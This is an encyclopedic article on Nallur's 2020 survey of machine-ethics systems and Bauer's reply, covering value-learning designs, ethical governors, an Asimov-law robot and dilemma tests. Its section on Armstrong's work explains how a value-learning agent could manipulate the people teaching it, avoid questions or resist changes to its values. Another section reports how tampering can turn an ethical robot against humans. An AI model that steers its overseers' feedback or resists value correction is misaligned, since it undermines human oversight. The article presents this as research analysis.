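# Nallur's 2020 survey of machine ethics systems and Bauer's reply

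## Machine ethics and the two papers of July 2020

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves act on ethical considerations. In July 2020, the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a survey of the subject and a reply to it. Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, wrote the survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020). He reviewed robots and programs that researchers had built or designed to act ethically, and found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which use, which technique suits which theory, or how to check the result. William A. Bauer, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, wrote the reply, *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Bauer, 2020). He did not dispute these findings but argued that the survey left out several theories a machine could follow, along with the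 larger question of how a society should govern such machines. In under thirty pages, the two papers set out the choices that face anyone who builds a machine of this kind: which ethics to put in, by what method, how to test it, and who gets a say.

Both papers are in volume 26, issue 5, the survey on pages 2381–2399 and the reply on pages 2401–2410. The reply appeared online on 6 July, two days before the survey. It first appeared without a reference to the survey. The journal restored the reference with a correction on 29 September and attributed the omission to a miscommunication with the copy editor. Both papers belong to a topical collection on brain-based and artificial intelligence, which grew out of a workshop in Chicago in May 2018. Bauer's reply is one of several commentaries on articles in the collection, which may be why it reads more as an addition to the survey than as an attack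 on it.

### Machines that take ethics into account

Much of AI ethics concerns people, such as the engineer who trains a system on biased data, the company that sells it and the police force that buys it. Machine ethics concerns what happens inside the machine when it selects an action. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a larger survey from December 2020, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues use an older definition of the field as "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, define their subject as the integration of moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. The later definition fits the 2020 exchange better, because a machine such as a well-built lift can have good consequences for its users without weighing options.

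An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a scale by the philosopher James Moor that has four levels. The lowest level covers machines that merely have an ethical impact, such as an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker. Next are "implicit" ethical agents, such as an aircraft autopilot, which is designed with care for safety but has no ethics as such in its software. "Explicit" ethical agents use ethical knowledge or reasoning in their decisions, and the researchers in Nallur's survey were aiming for this level. Full ethical agents can also justify their judgements, and so far only human beings qualify.

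Some philosophers object to the word "agent" here because they think moral agency requires consciousness and intentions, which no present machine seems to have. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the dispute by writing "ethical machine" instead. Another way to avoid it is to use Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's idea of functional morality. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe this idea as a middle ground in their 2025 position paper, *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* A system has functional morality if it has a moderate degree of autonomy, can notice that a situation is morally significant, and makes acceptable choices in it. The exchange between Nallur and Bauer requires only this kind of morality.

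### One patient and three theories

Nallur describes a 2006 medical advice program using the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save their life by curing an infection. He writes that the ethically accepted course is to try to change the patient's mind. The patient may not foresee the consequences of refusing, in which case the decision is not fully autonomous. The program therefore gave the patient's autonomy a lower priority and advised the nurse to try again. The nurse could follow or ignore the advice.

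Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, judges outcomes by happiness or welfare. A consequentialist machine would compare the likely outcomes of the nurse trying again and not trying again. It would need to estimate the chance that a second conversation succeeds, the value of the patient's recovery, and the harm from the distress and lost trust that pressure may cause. Because a life is at stake and trying again takes only a conversation, the machine would favour trying. However, these estimates are hard to make. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that different measures of welfare can give different answers, and that it may be wrong simply to add up the welfare of different people even when each number is sound.

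On a deontological view, duties require or forbid some acts whatever the outcome. In this case, the duty to respect the patient's choice conflicts with the duty to protect the patient from harm. A machine that treats both duties as absolute cannot resolve the conflict, so its designer must rank them or specify when one yields to the other. The 2006 program took the second approach, giving less weight to the duty to respect the patient's choice if the patient did not understand the consequences of refusing.

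Virtue ethics bases right action on good character, learned by practice and example. The right action is what a compassionate and honest nurse would do, which is probably to ask why the patient is refusing before repeating the advice. This approach is sensible but hard to program. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that nobody can tell from a single act, or even a series of them, whether a machine or a person is virtuous, because the reasons behind the acts matter too.

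So far the three theories recommend much the same thing, but they disagree if the patient fully understands that refusal may mean death and still refuses. A deontologist who ranks autonomy first will tell the nurse to stop. A consequentialist who judges each act separately (an act utilitarian, if welfare is what counts) may recommend more pressure, or even a lie, if that would save the patient. A rule utilitarian asks which general rule about refusals does the most good over many patients, and could well decide against lying, since people who expect nurses to deceive them will stay away from hospitals. The virtuous nurse would neither badger the patient nor walk off, which is good advice for a person but gives a programmer little to encode.

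It can also be hard to tell from a system's code which ethical theory it follows. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a rule-utilitarian machine may contain exactly the same rules as a deontological one. The difference is whether the rules hold because they maximise well-being in the long run or because they state our duties.

Designers must also choose how to put ethics into the machine. In a top-down design, people give it principles in advance. For example, a programmer might write a rule that the machine should advise the nurse to try again if refusal is likely to be fatal and the patient does not understand this. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns ethical behaviour from cases or feedback. The programmer might supply many past refusals, each with an ethicist's verdict, and have the machine find the pattern. Top-down systems behave predictably, but designers may lose something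 when they turn loosely worded human knowledge into exact rules. Bottom-up systems avoid that translation, but may learn the wrong rule or fail on a case unlike those in the training data. The antibiotic program combined both methods. Its designers took their framework from an established set of principles in medical ethics, then had the program derive general rules from training cases.

### Why put ethics inside the machine

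Nallur counts a machine as autonomous when it has effective power to decide about goals and its decisions lead to action in the real world. By this definition, traffic lights that adjust their own timing already have some autonomy. His case for giving such machines ethics begins with his doubt that human supervision can scale. People currently insist on a human in the loop for life-and-death decisions, but emergency vehicles may soon choose the hospital and the route themselves. After a large accident, a person who had to approve every choice would slow down rescue and treatment.

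He adds that designers cannot foresee every situation their systems will face, especially when those systems interact with people, animals and other machines. Designers may not even notice that they are making a moral decision. For example, somebody has to decide whether an ambulance system gives priority to a wounded adult with a good chance of recovery or to children, whatever their condition, and that choice can look like an ordinary technical setting. His last reason is that people will probably be readier to trust a machine if they know that moral principles guide and constrain it.

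The argument from speed is weaker than it may seem, because even if nobody can approve each decision as it comes, a committee can set the policy beforehand and leave the machine to apply it. Unforeseen situations are a stronger argument, because no committee has ruled on them. But they are also a problem for many of the designs in the survey, since rules written in advance don't cover them either, as Nallur himself says of rule-based systems. His claim about trust is a prediction, supported by one paper on self-driving cars. Publishing a machine's principles could just as well lower trust, if people read them and disagree.

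Nallur wants the ethics of machines to "reflect the social milieu they operate in". Bauer calls this a rather descriptivist approach, in which designers find out what values a society actually holds and build those in. The approach leaves open whether those values are good, and Nallur's three reasons would hold equally well in a society whose values were terrible.

A more basic objection is that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the most ethical course. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that declining to act is itself a moral choice, and that a ban would give up benefits such as the traffic accidents that self-driving cars could prevent. This answer works well against a general ban, but it is weaker in the antibiotic case, where the program only advises and a nurse is already present, so leaving the decision to a person has almost no drawback.

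### Three surveys of one field

How far Nallur's findings describe the whole field depends on which systems he looked at, and he states no search method. He discusses implementations first by technique and then by domain, for instance robots, unmanned vehicles or systems of interacting software agents. He then compares ten systems, from papers of 2015 to 2019, on seven points:

- whether the researchers ran user studies
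- whether they ran simulations
- how the system represents actions
- how it represents ethical rules or values
- whether it considers one agent or several
- whether it keeps learning
- whether outsiders can download the code

Tolmeijer and colleagues, by contrast, searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality", which gave 706 results. They excluded pure theory and kept 37 papers that had ethical behaviour as their main focus and described a system in enough detail for somebody to build it. They then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors, starting from these 37 and another 29 that nearly qualified, until nothing new met their criteria. The final set was 49 papers on 48 machines.

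The team sorted the papers by ethical theory, by non-technical matters such as top-down or bottom-up design and the method of evaluation, and by technology. Two philosophers and a computer scientist each judged the ethical theory, and if they still disagreed about a paper after several rounds, they labelled it ambiguous. The team sent a draft to 45 of the systems' authors. Eighteen replied, twelve of them with proposed changes or extra citations, and the team changed its classification of four papers.

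The classification lists fifteen systems as deontological and nine as consequentialist. Two follow particularism, the view that general principles are only rules of thumb and that each case needs its own assessment. Twelve combine theories, four leave the choice to the user, and eight are ambiguous. None relies on virtue ethics alone. Even the specialists could not always tell which theory a machine followed, which supports Nallur's report of a field without a settled approach better than his own ten systems do. But the two surveys overlap. Going by author and year, seven of his ten systems are also in the larger collection.

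Nallur worries that the work is concentrated in very few domains, while Tolmeijer and colleagues found that almost three in four of the papers they surveyed were not specific to any domain. These statements are compatible because researchers tend to propose a general method and then try it on a robot or a simulated vehicle. Nallur also complains that researchers treat ethics as a generalist concern.

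A third survey, by J.-A. Cervantes and colleagues, appeared earlier in the same volume of *Science and Engineering Ethics*. They reviewed two decades of models of artificial moral agents and sorted them by the strategies and criteria the models use to deal with ethical problems. They concluded that the technology had a long way to go before it could replace human judgement in difficult, surprising or ambiguous moral situations. Vishwanath and Slavkovik call all three surveys comprehensive and say that they categorised the literature exhaustively. That description fits the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues but overstates the coverage of Nallur's, which is better read as a guide to how selected systems work.

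### Machine ethics and AI alignment

Machine ethics, the subject of both papers, differs from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. Vishwanath and Slavkovik consider alignment the older concern. They trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want. Machine ethics got its name and took shape only in the 2000s.

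The main difference they see is where the standards come from. Researchers in machine ethics take a theory from moral philosophy, such as a list of duties, and try to build it into an agent. Alignment researchers doubt that people will ever agree on such a theory, so they look for values that people with different outlooks can share, drawing on political philosophy and the theory of collective choice. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which doesn't require an ethical theory. People compare alternative answers from a language model, and developers use these preferences as the reward for further training.

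In the bedside case, a machine ethics researcher would ask which duty prevails when the patient refuses. An alignment researcher would ask whose intentions and values the program should serve (the patient's, the nurse's or the hospital's) and whether it does. In machine ethics, the program may have the wrong ethical theory, or a crude version of the right one. In alignment, a program that follows shared human values takes on the biases of whichever group supplied them, and needs retraining as the values change. Vishwanath and Slavkovik judge that neither field is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour.

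Their distinction between machine ethics and alignment is useful, but it does not classify every piece of work. By their test, Nallur's wish for machines that mirror the values of the society around them sounds more like alignment than machine ethics. So does one of the ten systems he compares, a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. It deals with agents that learn their values over time and may resist a change to those values or encourage one that suits them.

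## How the systems built from 2006 to 2019 work

Every system in Nallur's survey has to describe a situation in a form a computer can use, compare the possible actions with some stored version of ethics, and then act or give advice. The systems differ most in what they store, which may be numbers learned from experts, logical rules, penalties, or a reward that the machine has to discover.

### Principles learned from ethicists' verdicts

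MedEthEx, the 2006 antibiotic program, was the first in a series by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. It relied on prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them in a given case. The Andersons then built EthEl, for elder care, and later GenEth, which derives an ethical principle for any field from cases that ethicists have judged.

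*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) uses the example of a car that can take control from its driver. For each case, an ethicist names the features that matter, and each action gets an integer for how far it satisfies or violates the matching duty. In one case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane. Taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane. On respect for the driver's autonomy, leaving the driver alone scores 1 and taking control scores −1. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so GenEth subtracts the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver alone and stores the case as (0, 0, 2). In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. GenEth stores that case as (0, 2, −2), because taking control does better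 on staying in lane but worse on respect for autonomy.

GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It starts with a principle that approves either action in every case, and tightens it until it gives no wrong verdicts. After the case of the clear lane, the principle counts an action as preferable if it is no more than 1 point worse on autonomy. This principle fails in the case of the drifting driver, so GenEth replaces it with a longer one. An action is now preferable if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on either lane-keeping or autonomy. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a feature or widen the scale.

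The Andersons print the principle that GenEth derives from four cases, which can be tested on another of their examples. A person is standing in the road, and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake. If the car takes control, it does 2 points better on preventing harm and 2 points worse on respecting the driver's autonomy. A car following the four-case principle would leave the driver in control to hit the pedestrian, because one clause of the principle accepts a loss of up to 3 points on preventing harm. The ethicist's verdict is that the car should take over, and GenEth has to revise the principle when this verdict is added.

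In Scientific American, the Andersons described a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take medicine. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used this method in a simulated and a real eldercare robot. Software turns the sensor data into a list of true-or-false perceptions, works out how each action would fare on each duty, and sorts the actions by the learned principle. Nallur thinks moving from software to simulation to a real robot could remove ethical "bugs" before deployment, though he notes that nobody tested MedEthEx with users in a real setting. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, so by their own account the method does not settle the most disputed cases.

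### Governors and constraints

An ethical governor is a software module that checks a machine's planned actions and blocks or changes those that break its rules. Nallur traces the first ones to 2006 work by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who wrote the rules in formal logic. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a later robot by Bringsjord's group that guards a prisoner of war and must choose whether to respond violently to an attack. Its logic specifies which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory in given circumstances.

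Nallur's objection about speed will weaken as computers improve, but his objections about contradictions and unforeseen situations are harder to meet. Even simple contradictions among rules and facts undermine the guarantees, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A robot with two conflicting rules could therefore "prove" that any action is allowed.

Ronald Arkin's 2008 design for autonomous weapons uses constraints. Nallur distinguishes rules, which specify the actions a machine may take in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must never happen. Arkin wanted robots to obey the laws of war, and proposed a governor that keeps unethical acts out of consideration, a control system that constrains unethical plans, and an "adaptor" that turns unethical actions into ethical ones. Nallur says constraints give mathematical certainty that a machine will never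 reach a given state. That certainty holds only for the machine's own description of the world, so a constraint against firing on civilians does not protect someone whom the sensors have classed as a combatant. Nallur adds that no known governor could judge whether the harm of an attack is proportionate to its military purpose. The design does not specify how to judge whether an act is permissible, and Winfield and colleagues note that Arkin did not test it on real robots.

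In 2017, Jaeeun Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for health care. Their robot watches a conversation between a carer and a patient with Parkinson's disease. It detects how loudly the patient speaks, when the patient stands up to leave, and when the carer asks the patient to take a medicine. Software turns these signals into logical statements, and if they match a rule drawn from medical guidelines, the robot speaks and gestures. For instance, it may warn the carer that the patient has reacted badly to the medicine before. These rules are far easier to apply than the laws of war, but loudness is a crude signal, since a patient may shout because the carer is hard of hearing.

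### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

Nallur gives the most detail on a robot built by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It follows the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
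3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the first or second law.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) uses the laws to demonstrate its method because they were written for robots, and gives them no special status. An ordinary robot controller turns goals into tasks and tasks into movements. Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth layer, which Nallur calls a consequence engine, that predicts the result of each possible action and judges it.

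The researchers used two small humanoid robots, one of them standing in for a human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The robots could walk to two tables, A and B, one of which the researchers designated as dangerous. The stand-in walked more slowly than the ethical robot, and each stopped if the other came within half a metre, so the ethical robot could protect the "human" by getting in the way.

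Suppose the human orders the robot to go to B and then walks toward A, which is dangerous. About once a second, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It infers from the direction of the human's gaze that the human is heading for A, and assumes a straight path.
2. It lists five places it could go, namely A, B and three points along the human's path. It drops any point that it cannot reach before the human does.
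3. It simulates where it and the human would end up in each case.
4. It scores the results and heads for the best one.

Nallur describes the scores as penalties, the largest for breaking the first law and the smallest for breaking the third. With illustrative penalties of 100, 10 and 1, one pass could look like this:

| Robot's option | Predicted result | First law | Second law | Third law | Total |
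|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | Human reaches the danger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Go to A | Human halts in time, robot is in danger | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Path, point nearest the human | Robot cannot get there first | – | – | – | dropped |
| Path, middle point | Human halts, robot is safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Path, point nearest A | Human halts, robot is close to danger | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The robot goes to the middle point and blocks the way. Once the human has stopped, there is no longer a penalty for going to B, so the robot carries out its order. The real robot did this in the last of four experiments. In the other three, it avoided the dangerous table when left to itself, walked to that table when ordered to, and approached the danger without an order when that was the only way to stop the human.

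The actual scoring was smoother than fixed penalties. Vanderelst and Winfield gave the human and the robot each a safety score between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The score is 0.5 at 25 centimetres and about 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the human's score is 0.75 or lower (about 36 centimetres or less), the robot ignores both its orders and its own safety. Otherwise it takes both into account. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a different system that is closer to Nallur's account, since it gives each action a separate utility for each of Asimov's laws.

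The engine could send the robot to a new destination, although Nallur also writes that it told the robot what not to do, rather than what to do. The first law requires some such ability, because a module that only blocks the robot's own actions could not stop a person from walking into danger.

He calls the robot's sense of ethics "extremely fragile" because a small change in the code, even a typing error that leaves the program valid, could reverse its priorities. In the example above, if a programmer types 1 instead of 100 for the first law, going to B has a penalty of 1 and blocking the human has a penalty of at least 10. The program will run without an error message, but the robot will follow its order while the human walks into danger.

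The robot's builders supplied evidence for this worry. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had a robot help a "human" choose between two buttons, one of which brought a reward. The robot could point to a button, walk to one or do nothing. In a 2016 draft, they give the line of code that scores an action. If the score is the human's outcome, the robot points out the right button whenever the human heads for the wrong one. If it is the robot's own outcome, the robot takes the reward for itself. If it is the human's outcome with a minus sign in front, the robot points to the wrong button and makes the human lose.

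One wrong character can make any software fail, and careful testing should catch the typing error, so it is a weak argument against ethical robots on its own. Deliberate tampering is more serious, and Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethics makes it easier by concentrating a robot's behaviour in a few rules that an attacker can target. They still advocated ethical robots in their 2016 draft, but in the 2018 paper they express serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

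The design can also fail even when the code has no errors. In an earlier account of the Asimov robot, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, sent two humans toward two dangerous places. The robot went to the one who was further from danger, which its builders had not foreseen. It added up the safety of both humans for a single action and had no way to plan one rescue after another. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, report that an older and simpler robot in the same situation rescued at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. On the website Robohub, Winfield describes a run in which this older robot dithered and saved neither.

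Replacing the numbers with explicit comparisons can make such a design easier to inspect. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a governor that stores Asimov's laws as declared rules and uses them to rank the robot's possible tasks. A wrong priority is easier to spot in a readable rule than in a formula. Explicit comparisons don't solve the two-human problem, which came from the rules themselves.

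### Checking plans and learning rewards

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system has a certain property. Louise Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied one form of it, model checking, to the plans of an unmanned aircraft. Zhong and colleagues report that the system ranks ethical rules about damage to the aircraft and collisions with objects, people and manned aircraft. For example, an aircraft whose engine has failed might be able to land on a busy road, on a field with parked vehicles, or on rocks that would wreck it. If the policy ranks people above property and other people's property above the aircraft, the planner picks the rocks. The planner will also break the ordinary rules of the air if the ethical ranking requires it. The model checker examines a mathematical model of the aircraft and its surroundings to establish that the planner always chooses the least unethical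 plan.

Verifying four properties took four days. The team can do this before a flight, so the delay matters mainly if the situation or the permitted policies change during the flight. Nallur expects such changes to become more common as aircraft gain autonomy. He also objects that the method assumes only one possible plan, which does not fit his own description of a planner that chooses the least unethical of several plans. His stronger point is that a proof covers only the contexts the designers put into the model.

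Reinforcement learning relies on feedback instead of prior proof. The machine tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. David Abel and colleagues (2016) proposed treating an ethical principle as a hidden reward that the machine must learn. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which actions have uncertain results and the machine sees only part of the situation.

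Suppose a care robot estimates a 70% chance that a resident wants help getting dressed. Welcome help is worth 10 points, unwelcome help is worth −20, and leaving the resident alone is worth 0. Helping at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If asking first subtracts 1 point and reveals what the resident wants, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The robot should therefore ask, and it can reach that decision without a programmed rule about asking.

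Nallur likes that the designer need not commit to a definite ethical stance, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reward. The machine can also only learn values that show up in what it observes. If the resident hides their embarrassment, the robot will learn that its help is welcome. Nallur adds that finding the best behaviour can be computationally impossible, which limits how complex the situations can be.

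### Several principles and several agents

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a 2017 project by Felix Lindner and colleagues, can be used to evaluate the same action under several ethical principles. A person first draws a causal graph, with arrows from actions to their consequences and no loops. Each principle is a logical formula, and the software checks whether the formula holds for a given action in the graph.

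Suppose a health robot can lie to a patient to get them to exercise. The exercise is worth 5 points and the deception −2. If the robot tells the truth, the patient stays on the sofa, which is worth −1. Act utilitarianism favours the lie, because its consequences add up to 3 points. A principle that looks only for the least bad consequence favours the truth, because −1 is less bad than −2. HERA can report both verdicts, but a designer must still decide which principle the robot should follow. Nallur is concerned that people must build the graphs in advance and the robot cannot revise them when it gets new information.

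Marc Serramia and colleagues (2018) dealt with groups of machines and treated the choice of norms as an optimisation problem. Each norm permits, requires or forbids an action for an agent, and supports certain moral values. Some norms exclude each other, some can replace each other, and some are more general versions of others. In a care home that values privacy and safety, for example, one norm might forbid robots to enter bedrooms at night, another might require hourly bedside checks, and a third might require the robots to answer every call bell by intercom. The ban and the bedside checks exclude each other, so a solver would pick the ban and the intercom, the smallest compatible set that supports both values. The method settles conflicts cleanly, but people still have to specify which norms support which values, and most of the ethical disagreement would be about that.

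Nicolas Cointe and colleagues (2016) gave each agent a description of what is good, what is right and which ethical principles it prefers, so it can judge other agents' behaviour as well as its own. Fiona Berreby and colleagues (2018) used a logic of events to trace which actions caused which results and what would have happened otherwise. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 design adds a higher-level utility function meant to remove an agent's incentive to resist or encourage changes to its values.

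### Nallur's grid

Nallur sorts the systems into a grid by technique and domain. The "hybrid" row contains the Andersons' eldercare robot, which combines inductive logic programming with reasoning from past cases. The grid also includes a 2011 paper by Alan Mackworth on constraints for robots.

| Technique | Robots and robot simulations | Unmanned vehicles and other cyber-physical systems | Software only |
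|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Bringsjord 2006; Vanderelst and Winfield 2018 | Dennis 2016 | |
| Constraint satisfaction | Arkin 2008; Mackworth 2011 | | Cointe 2016 |
| Reinforcement learning | | | Abel 2016 |
| Causal networks | Lindner 2017 (HERA) | | |
| Normative agents | | | Serramia 2018; Cointe 2016; Armstrong 2015 |
| Hybrid | Anderson 2019 | | |

Ten of the eighteen cells in Nallur's grid are empty, and the middle column has a single entry, which supports his complaint that the work covers few domains. But the grid does not classify the techniques reliably. It lists Dennis's work under rules, although the text presents it as formal verification, which has no row. Cointe's work appears twice. Berreby's system and Shim and Arkin's system are missing, although Nallur includes both in his later comparison of ten. The Asimov robot is also under rules, but its builders present internal simulation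 as an addition to the logic-based methods that dominated the field. Nallur admits that he had to infer some of the techniques, and that it is hard to be definitive when the code is not always public.

### From logic to written principles

The 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues still lists many systems that use logic or utilities, but it also shows newer trends towards machines based on virtue ethics and the use of large collections of moral judgements. Four of its seven examples of virtue ethics machines date from 2021 or later. In 1999, researchers in engineering ethics could draw on about 400 published cases. The newer SCRUPLES dataset has 32,000 real-life situations, and the Moral Machine experiment gathered over 40 million choices about accidents with self-driving cars. Zhong and colleagues chose representative examples and did not count the whole field, so their survey is better evidence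 that these approaches have spread than of how common they are.

The Andersons wanted machines to follow a consensus of ethicists, whereas most of the newer datasets record the judgements of the general public. This is closer to Nallur's wish for machines that reflect the society around them. Learning from data also makes a machine's decisions harder to explain, as Zhong and colleagues point out, because they depend on patterns in the data instead of a rule that someone can read.

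Developers of language models are using written principles again, now in ordinary prose. In 2022, Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and these comparisons supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The principles are set from the top down, and the model learns how to apply them from examples and feedback.

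Two of these documents handle conflicts differently. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and the reasons for them, and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by their source, with the company's own rules above those of developers and users. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares written constitutions for robots, including Asimov's three laws, automatically amended versions of them, and the Hippocratic oath.

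Training of this kind partly avoids the weakness that Nallur saw in the Asimov robot. A typing error in one principle is unlikely to reverse a language model's priorities, because the model learned them from many examples. For the same reason, nobody can read those priorities in its code, or prove in four days that it will always choose the least unethical plan.

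## How the systems were tested, and what Nallur concluded

Few researchers in machine ethics prove anything about their systems the way Dennis's team did for its aircraft. According to Nallur, the most popular check is the dilemma test, in which researchers give a system a standard moral dilemma, usually in simulation, and count the test as a success if the system resolves the dilemma as expected. Nallur calls these dilemmas "whetstones" and lists four in common use.

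### Four dilemmas

The most popular test is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it onto a track where five men are working or onto one with a single man. A program that passes has drawn the conclusion that follows from the theory its designers chose. That conclusion may still be wrong, because the theories disagree. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) considers a version in which a machine decides on behalf of a train company. Under one theory, it should switch tracks to kill one person instead of five, because five deaths make a worse headline. Under another, switching is wrong because it actively causes a death.

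In the burning room, which David Abel and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object that a person values. The choice would be easy if the robot knew how much the person valued the object compared with the robot, but it has no time to find out. A robot that passes can act sensibly on incomplete information about someone's values.

The lying robot, from the HERA project, is a health robot that can get a patient to exercise by lying. A pass means only that the software applied each ethical principle correctly to the same facts.

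The fourth dilemma, cake or death, is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. A robot is unsure whether it should bake people a cake or kill them. Stuart Armstrong devised the problem for a purpose other than testing which one the robot chooses, though baking the cake would seem to count as a pass.

### How an agent can steer what it learns

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied agents that learn their values from people while they work. Such an agent already has some values, which can give it a reason to influence what people teach it. It could question people who are tired, choose whom to ask, or ask leading questions. In the trolley problem, people tend to react differently to diverting a train onto someone and pushing someone in front of it, so the agent could present whichever version gets the answer that suits it.

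In Armstrong's example, the agent assigns a 50% chance to cake being right and a 50% chance to death being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask beforehand which is right. Each cake is worth 1 point if cake is right, and each death is worth 1 point if death is right. If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do as it is told and has an equal chance of earning 1 point or 3, for an expected value of 2. A well-designed agent will therefore ask.

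The "naive" version of the problem arises when an agent judges its future actions by its present values. It predicts that after asking it will either bake a cake or cause three deaths, but it still gives each outcome half its value. Asking then has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. This is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The solution is for the agent to judge each future action by the values it will hold at that time.

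This repair doesn't fix the "sophisticated" version. If the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, and three deaths are still worth 1.5 points. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would ask. In both cases, it scores higher by steering its values toward whatever is easiest to produce.

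Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every possible set of values *u* and every action *a*:

expected future credence in *u*, given *a* = present credence in *u*

Credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that something is correct. The agent can still learn under this condition, because asking may move its credence in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers both equally likely. But an agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already believe that cake is correct, so it gains nothing by not asking.

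Under this condition, the agent can still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is moral before it acts. It expects to learn that the moral option is the harder one to make. Its expected credence in each option stays at 0.5, but the news would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

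Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, so he turned to a simpler design. Whenever people change the agent's values, it receives a compensating number of points, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. One drawback is that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong's argument is mathematical, and he did not test a program.

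Abel and colleagues did use cake or death as a test. According to Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Abel's team compared three policies: baking at once, killing at once, and asking first. Asking first came out best. But Abel's agent considers both answers equally likely, so the test does not cover Armstrong's harder case, in which the agent can predict the answer. Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that killing three people earns 3 points in one of the model's possible states, which makes it the morally best act there. An agent can therefore pass this test and still be ready to kill if told that killing is right.

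### Are dilemmas a fair test?

Nallur accepts that critics may find the four dilemmas too narrow, or think they reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. He would address the narrowness by adding dilemmas from more domains. That would not answer an objection by the legal scholar Barbara Fried, which *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) summarises. In trolley problems, an individual makes a one-off choice that leads directly to consequences known in advance. A care robot makes many small decisions without knowing how they will turn out, so it could handle every trolley case correctly and still misjudge how likely a resident is to fall.

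Success on one dilemma also doesn't reliably predict success on another. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, mention the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs. A utilitarian who only counts lives treats this like the trolley problem, so a program that passes the trolley test by counting lives will recommend the killing.

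Travis LaCroix makes a more basic objection in *A Category Mistake* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He argues that using thought experiments to certify that an algorithm is moral misapplies them, and that the results can be catastrophic if people mistake the proxy for the thing they want to measure. Philosophers typically use dilemmas to expose weaknesses in a theory, which a dilemma can do well even if nobody agrees on the answer.

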